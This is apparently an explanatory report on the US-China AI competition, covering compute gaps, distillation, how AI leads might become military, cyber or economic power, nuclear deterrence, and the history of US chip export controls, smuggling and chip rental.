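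The $5.6 million covers only the final run. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s, and estimated that they had spent $1.63 billion on servers. If that is right, the final run could have been completed in less than 12 days on the H800s alone. The H800s would have been available for experiments and for running models the rest of the time, and the other chips would have been available throughout.

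DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2023 interview about High-Flyer that "we've always aimed to deploy as much computational power as possible". The firm wanted to run larger experiments. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 A100s, and only four other Chinese companies had as many.

DeepSeek still had far less compute than its American rivals. The chips on SemiAnalysis's list come to about 28,000 H100e, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 400,000 at the end of 2024. This 14 to 1 ratio is twice the national ratio, so DeepSeek cannot have kept up by acquiring an unusually large share of the world's chips, and better methods must explain much more of its success.

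Methods spread in both directions, though. Western researchers soon reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, and American companies had already found some of its methods without publishing them. When two laboratories adopt the same method, their effective compute rises by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that companies respond to such savings by training smarter models rather than spending less. DeepSeek therefore showed that a laboratory can reach a given level of ability with fewer chips than many people had assumed, but it did not show that extra chips bring no benefit.

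By 2026 DeepSeek was trying to reduce its models' need for scarce hardware. According to Inc. Russia, the company says V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as the previous generation to store the text it is working on. If that holds up in use, it would ease China's shortage of this memory. In September DeepSeek also announced joint work with Huawei on software for Ascend chips.

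### Distillation and other reasons for the short lag

Shared methods reduce the predicted lag to about a year, which is still longer than most testers find. Much of the remaining dispute is about distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This takes much less compute than discovering how to produce good answers. It differs from stealing the model because it requires access to the model but not to its weights.

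Many people believe that distillation produced much of China's recent progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026). Several Chinese laboratories deny this, and nobody outside them knows how much distillation has helped them.

One comparison seems to support the suspicion. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 120 times as many operations to train as DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out five months later, yet the two models' scores are only one point apart. Five months of ordinary algorithmic progress would explain less than a twofold difference in operations. But Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 figure speculative. It also estimates that GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth of the operations, so Grok 4's developer, SpaceXAI, may simply have used its compute poorly.

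Distillation has limits as a way to catch up. A laboratory cannot copy a model before it has access to it, and American companies increasingly hide the reasoning that leads to an answer. The Decoder says distillation may be why Kimi K3 is weak at developing exploits. That would make sense if American models refused requests for exploits, since K3 would then have had few good answers to learn from.

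Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. If such defences work, the Chinese lag, now three to six months, could grow to about nine, according to Tom's Hardware. Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it could get fewer chips. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell whether the distillation defences or the chip rules caused it.

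Chips that China obtains despite the controls explain less. Counting every rented and smuggled chip as Chinese reduces the American lead to about six to one, which takes only two months off the predicted 2.2 years. The extra chips may matter more to particular laboratories, as Z.ai's delays suggest.

A laboratory's compute also depends on how many developers share its country's chips. American compute is split among many users, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that China's Ascend chips were also spread among dozens of developers. A Chinese laboratory with a tenth of the compute available to China would have about 280,000 H100e, a sixth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That is close to the ratio between the two countries' total compute, so differences in how concentrated the chips are probably matter little unless Beijing forces laboratories to pool theirs.

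Finally, a state can be slightly behind on benchmarks but far behind in how much it can use its models. Benchmarks measure how well a model does a task, not how many copies its owner can run. If two states had equally good models but one had seven times as many chips, that state could get much more work from them. Chinese models are often cheap to run, which could offset part of this gap. AISI estimated that its longest attack simulation cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. But prices depend on profit margins as well as compute, and Opus 4.6 is the stronger model. CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. Savings of that size cannot make up for a sevenfold shortage of chips.

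### Whether automated research would lengthen the lag

If AI systems can do AI research, a state with more chips can run more AI researchers. These systems look for better algorithms, which raise the state's effective compute and let it train better models and run more of them. American companies might also keep the resulting methods secret. The predicted lag of one year assumes that such methods spread, so the lag would then be longer.

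This might not appear in the lag in months at first. Suppose both states' compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and both have used the same methods until now. Automated research then raises the leader's yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to ninefold, while the trailing state stays at threefold. After a year, the ratio of effective compute has tripled from 7.2 to about 22, but the lag is still about 12 months, because the trailing state has only just reached the level the leader had when it began to speed up. After two years, the ratio is 65 and the lag is 16 months. These growth rates are illustrative, but if automated research can speed up the leader in this way, a steady lag in months would be poor evidence that a race was still close.

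Waiting for experiments, which need chips, would slow automated research everywhere, however many AI researchers there are. This common objection does not show that the lag would stay short, because the trailing state has fewer chips for experiments too. The spread of ideas is a better reason to expect a short lag. If the leader releases its models, rivals can learn from their outputs, and methods also spread between laboratories through published papers and staff who change jobs. These channels would narrow if the leader kept its best models for its own research.

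The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AISI found that open models' lag on cyber tasks shrank from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence fell from 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May and 3 percent in October.

Other measures moved the opposite way. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models lag by four months on average, up from three in an earlier estimate. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which also combines several tests, while the best Chinese model scored 47, though the index had recently changed its method. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that the shorter lag it measured does not predict whether open models will match them.

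None of these figures isolates the effect of automated research. The tests that show a narrowing gap mostly compare released models on well-defined tasks, where distillation and shared methods would help most. The signs of a widening gap are recent, and tighter chip rules and defences against distillation could explain them even if automation played no part. The case that automated research will lengthen the lag therefore still depends more on reasoning about how it would do so than on measured effects.

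Some Americans already aim to make China lag further behind. In an essay that Qian quotes, Amodei argues that American companies can slow down for safety only by as much as they are ahead of China, so they should keep the lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

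## How more capable AI becomes power over other states

A better AI model gives one government power over another only when someone uses it to make weapons, break into networks, produce more goods or bargain over who else may have it. Each of these uses takes several further steps, and much of the disagreement about how much a lead in AI matters is about which of those steps will fail.

### Military use

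AI can help armed forces find targets, hit them and design new weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. A model that sorts this material quickly shortens the time between spotting a target and striking it. Autonomous weapons can keep operating when an enemy jams their links to an operator. A model that does engineering could also help design new weapons faster.

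The weakest step is turning a design into a working force. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes this point in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Even if AI generates brilliant ideas for a drone swarm, a state must still build the factories, settle thousands of small production questions and train its units to fight with the new weapon. Fearon concludes that the largest military gains may go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient, which depends on politics and organisation as much as on the model.

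He also guesses that better surveillance and targeting will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground. Early users can still gain a lot, as when drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances.

### Cyber offence and defence

AI models can take effect most directly in cyber operations, because software needs no factory. An attacker finds a flaw, writes code to exploit it, moves through the network undetected, and steals or destroys something.

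In 2026 a few American models became much better at hacking. According to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*, Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and later put the number above 10,000. These are the company's own figures, but they fit the jump in cyber ability that AISI measured in April. AISI simulated the long attacks in its tests, however, and a real network with alert defenders may be harder to attack.

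Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. At first it gave the model only to the American and British governments and about 50 mostly American organisations. According to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*, it refused European Union regulators access, while three Japanese banks reportedly got the model after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. In June Anthropic widened access to around 200 organisations, adding 15 countries.

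A cyber advantage is hard to keep or bargain with. When Anthropic's partners repair a flaw in a common program, the repair protects users everywhere, including in China. A government can keep a flaw secret and use it for spying or at the start of a war, but it can't easily threaten a rival with it, because describing the flaw lets the rival fix it. Rivals also catch up, and the best open models are only months behind on cyber tasks.

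It is still unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI could speed up both attack and defense (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Fearon adds that commanders who suspect a rival has got into their systems will trust their own complex operations less. If both sides worry about this, they might be slightly less willing to start a war.

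### Economic growth

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that advanced chips may come to define a nation's power. A chip that runs a capable AI agent does work that would otherwise need a skilled employee, so a country can turn money directly into labour. The size of its population then matters less than the quality of its models and the number of chips it has to run them. A richer state can buy more weapons, offer more aid and withstand sanctions for longer.

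A short lead in models adds little power through economic growth. Suppose AI raised one country's growth to 7 percent a year while a rival waiting for equally good models grew at 2 percent. After six months, the first country's economy would have grown only about 2.4 percent relative to its rival's. If the difference lasted ten years because the rival never had enough chips to use its models widely, the relative gain would be about 61 percent. These growth rates are invented, but they suggest that the sevenfold American lead in chips could matter much more to the economy than a lead of a few months in models.

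The step most likely to fail is firms putting the agents to work. An agent that can do an accountant's job adds nothing to output until a company trusts it with the accounts and finds other work for the accountant.

### Deciding who may buy chips or use models

Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the last route weaponised interdependence. In a 2019 article of that name, they argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure.

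Advanced chips are a similar hub, and the Gulf deals are an example of the resulting bargaining. The leading Emirati AI company, G42, began phasing out Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and Washington agreed to large chip exports the following year. US leverage may weaken as the chips arrive, because once OpenAI relies on a giant data centre in the Emirates, the Emirati government can also make demands.

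Washington can cut off access to AI models as well as chips. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version without the strongest cyber abilities, according to *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Berker, 2026). The order covered all non-Americans, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI*. Australia's security agencies had gained access to Mythos only two weeks before the order. A fortnight after the order, Washington eased the ban for "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

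This kind of leverage works only while customers have no alternative supplier, and using it encourages them to look for one. After the cut-off, Australian specialists called for their country to build its own AI. The French company Mistral was already in talks with European banks about a cybersecurity model, and OpenAI had offered the European Union its latest model after Anthropic refused. Few of these alternatives yet match the best American models. But the pressure is greatest on allies and partners that depend on American suppliers, and much weaker on China, which makes its own chips and models.

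### Whether a lead can become decisive

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, perhaps through new drones or a cyberattack that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overturn the nuclear balance and leave its rivals subject to its will, unable to resist even with nuclear weapons. Other writers call this a decisive strategic advantage.

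Their best argument, which doesn't depend on any particular weapon, is that superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would speed up all military research at once. A rival might counter one new weapon but not ten in quick succession. If research ran ten times faster, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

Many AI researchers take that sort of acceleration seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey measures opinion, however, and AI experts have no special knowledge of how long it takes to build weapons such as missiles.

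Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the conquistadors arrived with their weapons already made, while a state with superintelligence would at first have only designs for new weapons. The conquistadors were also helped by thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

Even some people who expect superintelligence soon see turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a serious obstacle. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a possible American national project to build advanced AI and establish control over it worldwide. They list gaining a decisive advantage as a separate challenge, alongside keeping the lead and avoiding war.

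If a decisive lead is coming, some signs should appear first. Companies' internal models would pull far ahead of the ones they sell. The time from the first sketch of a weapon to its use by troops would shrink from years to months. The leading state would start to press nuclear-armed rivals on matters those rivals could previously defend.

### Whether slow adoption would cancel a lead

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power by spreading through whole economies over decades. The countries that benefit most are those with enough ordinary engineers to put the technology to use, which may not be the countries that make the breakthroughs. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States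 spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and became the leading economic power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Adoption is slower because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about four decades to benefit much from electric power, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, rivals will have the same models long before the leader has made full use of them.

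The American government's experience with Mythos fits this view. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that in June 2026 agencies' technology chiefs said they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model or use it on their networks. Two weeks later, parts of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, lost access to Mythos 5. If the American government could not quickly use a model from Anthropic, an American company, for cyber defence, a task that suits the model well, other offices and armies will probably take longer.

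AI may still spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, while an AI agent can often work with software that an office already has. More importantly, some uses don't need wide adoption. A few dozen specialists with a strong model could attack a foreign network or design a weapon without any change in the rest of the economy. The argument that slow adoption will delay AI's effects is therefore strong for economic growth and for weapons that armies need in large numbers, but weak for cyber operations.

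Chips remain just as important under this argument, because using AI widely takes many of them. Slow adoption would therefore make a few months' lead in models less valuable and a large stock of compute more valuable. China could have the engineers that Ding considers decisive but not enough chips to run the AI they would use.

On this view, AI should raise productivity gradually over many years, and a country that uses slightly weaker models widely should do better than one that has the best models but whose firms are slow to use them. A sudden jump in one country's output within a year or two of an advance in its models would be strong evidence against this view.

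### What AI would have to do to nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A state leading in AI could therefore dominate a nuclear rival only by taking away its second strike, the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States. Its nuclear forces still make it fairly safe from invasion, and the enormous American advantage in wealth and weapons has not stopped its nuclear programme. A state could remove a rival's second strike by destroying all its weapons at once, disabling the systems that command them or shooting down any surviving missiles.

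**Submarines.** Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that nuclear submarines occasionally collide underwater. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites searching for wakes on the surface. The attacker would then have to follow every submarine and destroy them all almost simultaneously. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Even at 99 percent each, it is only about 90 percent, and one surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

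Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that might expose submarines and found that only AI for passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, can improve detection. He expects gradual gains and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, writes that new sensors will probably help submarines hide more than they help others find them. China and Russia keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, where they can place mines, drones and listening devices to ward off hunters.

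*Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020) describes a contrary forecast from an Australian study, which looked 30 years ahead and found that missile submarines' advantages were likely to disappear. The Cold War gives some support to both views. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of that period, when they were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters, but Winter-Levy notes that it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

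**Mobile missiles.** Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding these, because the task is to recognise patterns in huge collections of images, and China's public parades provide images of some of its launchers. A model could greatly reduce the area that an attacker would have to bombard. But the defender can cheaply counter this by hanging netting over roads, building decoys and moving the trucks at night or under cloud. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites used to find them.

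**Command systems.** The American command network has more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where they would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Cyberattack is the largest uncertainty, since outsiders know little about the weaknesses of these networks. An attacker would not know much either, and it could not test its malware on the real system without risking the war it hoped to avoid, so it would have to rely on a simulation.

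Silencing a government may not stop nuclear retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch missiles automatically. Long-range missiles can also operate on technology familiar to engineers of the 1950s, as Lawfare points out, so a nuclear state does not need advanced AI to keep its deterrent working.

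**Missile defence.** An attacker would have to intercept any weapons its attack missed. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming a rival has been too expensive rather than impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as its rival. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because much of the cost of aerospace products comes from engineering, legal work and administration. The state leading in AI could then afford thousands of satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors that its rival could not match.

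Pimpale's figures don't quite support a change that large. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which only makes it as expensive as the missile. In his example of a defence that wins, interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold cut. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up 49 to 69 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from factories and parts, for which he offers some examples but less evidence.

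The rival could also respond cheaply, with decoys or with weapons that do not fly through space, such as the very long-range nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia is already developing. On present evidence, nuclear deterrence between the great powers looks likely to survive a lead in AI. The main doubt is about speed, because countermeasures take time to build, and Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff in AI could change this conclusion.

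A reliable nuclear deterrent protects only a state's vital interests, and most trailing states have no nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks AI could help a state seize marginal territory even against a nuclear power. Fear of a disarming strike could also be dangerous long before such a strike was possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that nuclear states would move towards hair-trigger alert and read ambiguous signals as the start of an attack.

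Preparations for a disarming strike would be hard to hide because they would include large fleets of radar satellites and interceptors. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of one radar constellation in 2028 and is pursuing a missile shield called Golden Dome. If deterrence is holding, we should see China and Russia respond with more launchers, decoys and submarines, and American leaders remain as cautious with them in a crisis as they are now.

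### What Washington and Beijing say

American leaders often talk as if the race had a finish line. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In May 2026 he postponed an order on testing new models because he did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

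The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This argument favors selling American technology widely, and it depends more on adoption and leverage than on a sudden breakthrough.

Beijing's public plans focus mostly on adopting AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A month earlier, Premier Li Qiang had warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, which suggests that Beijing takes American control over access seriously. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

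Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe, especially since a state racing in secret would have good reason to talk about other things. But leaders' beliefs may matter more than the actual balance of power. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that a government could attack a rival's AI projects because it feared a disarming strike, even if AI could never make such a strike possible.

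## How export controls reduce a rival's supply of chips

Under an export control, a company needs its government's permission before it ships certain goods to certain buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to limit how many advanced chips China can buy, make and, most recently, rent. Chinese developers have still kept getting foreign chips by buying the models that remained legal, smuggling others and renting more in data centres abroad.

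### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the US export controls on chips. It sets a performance threshold so that companies can still trade ordinary processors freely. BIS mainly measures performance by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. It performs half as many 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is the same at either precision.

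A company needs a licence to sell chips above the threshold to many countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that it will approve sales to some buyers and weighs others case by case, but it usually presumes that it will refuse sales to the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Since the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect, the location of a buyer's ultimate parent company has also counted, so the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm faces the same presumption as the firm itself.

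Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, so controls that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss them. The United States therefore claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip remains under American rules even after a foreign company builds it into a server, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

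To enforce the controls, BIS relies heavily on sellers to check their customers. A seller breaks the rules if it ships a chip knowing that a forbidden user will get it. Sellers must also investigate warning signs, such as a data centre that won't reveal who owns its customers. Violators risk fines, prison or losing the right to export. These penalties probably deter large firms better than they deter a shell company that buys servers once and then disappears.

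### What each rule changed

The US rules of October 2022 restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, along with machines for making advanced chips. BIS said it wanted to slow China's military modernisation. It gave little notice, and later said that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which roughly matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but had slower connections to other chips.

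In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed as a criterion and added a limit on performance density, which is processing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third states, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The new rules ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had low processing power but fast memory.

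The December 2024 rule was aimed more at China's ability to make its own chips. It restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and additional chip-making tools, including some made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Huawei is now short of HBM.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the supply of AI chips worldwide. Under its AI diffusion rule, 18 allies could buy without limit, license applications for China still faced a presumption of denial, and every other country got a default allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 49,000 H100s. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the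 rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The Emirates' deal that month for 500,000 chips a year would have been at least ten times the default allowance.

The Trump administration's policy towards China changed direction several times. It banned sales of the H20 in April 2025. In July it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip (Alleyne, 2025, *Trump Says the US Will ‘Referee’ Nvidia’s Chip Talks with China*). On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip.

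In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to export chips to China if the chips have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 16,000, but its newer B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast, does not. The seller must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have received.

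An American laboratory must also test samples of the chips before export. That brings them into the United States, where a 25 percent duty applies to such chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

By mid-May 2026 no H200 had reached any of the ten approved Chinese buyers, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). Sales picked up by Nvidia's third quarter, when it sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. But on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had argued hardest for sales to China, had lost the chief executive's job the week before. BIS still allows case-by-case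 licences, so Nvidia could resume shipments.

The day before Kress spoke, BIS released a rule that extends the controls on owning chips to renting them. The rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the seller files monthly reports. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories such as TSMC's.

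Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule was due to take effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips. That week Trump told Fox News that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

American officials say they do not bargain over such controls, but the record casts some doubt on this. In September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that national security controls had not been open to negotiation in talks with China, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). But in November 2025, shortly after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, BIS issued its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025),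 which suspended a rule extending restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

### Chips that China bought legally

ChinaTalk's estimate of 460,000 H100e for legal purchases has a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. Grouping its figures by the rule in force shows what each rule did:

| Period | Main chips | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 201,000 | 63,000 |
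| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.53 million | 245,000 |

The October 2022 rule hardly reduced China's supply. Chinese companies bought 155,000 H100e in the following year, far more than in the two years before, and the only loss was some connection speed between chips. The October 2023 rule had a much larger effect. Legal purchases stayed almost flat over the next 18 months, at about 163,000 H100e a year, while the world's yearly supply was more than doubling, so China's legal purchases fell sharply as a share of the market.

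However, the 2023 rule was a weak limit on running models, because it allowed sales of the H20, which is at least as fast as an H100 at this task by IFP's comparison.

The table leaves out Nvidia's sales of Hopper chips in late 2026. If the $2.4 billion in sales was all for H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, it would have bought 80,000 chips, or 80,000 H100e. At that pace China would have doubled its legal stock in about a year and a half, so Nvidia's decision to stop selling them matters as much as some of the rules.

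### Smuggled chips

Smuggling grew after 2023, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut off the A800 and H800. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk uses that median for 2024 and adds its own median of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, for a total of about 450,000. Epoch AI's median is higher, at 660,000.

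These estimates come from models of hidden activity, so a single discovery can change them substantially. ChinaTalk gave each unknown quantity a range of likely values and ran 200,000 simulations. It raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press investigations that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s had been diverted or were missing. The low end of its estimated range is about the same, at 290,000, and could be right only if investigators and reporters had already found nearly all the diverted chips. The true total is probably well above that, although some of the reported chips may never have reached China.

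Trade records provide a partial check on estimates of chip smuggling. China's and Malaysia's figures for servers sent to China in 2024 and 2025 differ by about $3.2 billion. According to Quartz, one smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers holding 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the Malaysian gap would amount to 64,000 H100s, about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. Either smugglers also used other routes or the median is too high. The gap could also have causes other than smuggling, since customs offices often record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the country they go to first.

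The best-documented purchases are small. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, used Chinese government records to show that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were hidden inside much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. These purchases are firm evidence that banned chips reach the kind of user BIS worries about most, but they are little help in estimating how many banned chips reach China overall.

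Huang said there was no evidence of diversion and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him. A server's weight does little to prevent diversion when a buyer in a third country can receive it openly and ship it on labeled as something else.

Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones, because Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of them. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them.

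### Rented chips

Renting was probably China's largest source of foreign compute, at 1.03 million H100e by ChinaTalk's rough estimate. The largest projects are in Southeast Asia and include a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

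Most renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies was apparently legal. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because no chip, software or technology went to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. However, BIS says a licence was already required where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, so some operators may have been breaking the rules without knowing it.

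The November 2026 rule goes much further. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work count as one. The rule also covers non-Chinese customers that rent chips to train or supply models for a Chinese user, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

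Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The main exception is for computing used only to recommend products or content, as shops and social networks do. It does not cover systems that generate text, images or software.

A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting small amounts of compute at many unconnected sites. Replacing a million H100e this way would take more than 1,300 data centres, and the chips could not easily work together on a training run. This approach might still suit a smaller company that only wants to run a trained model.

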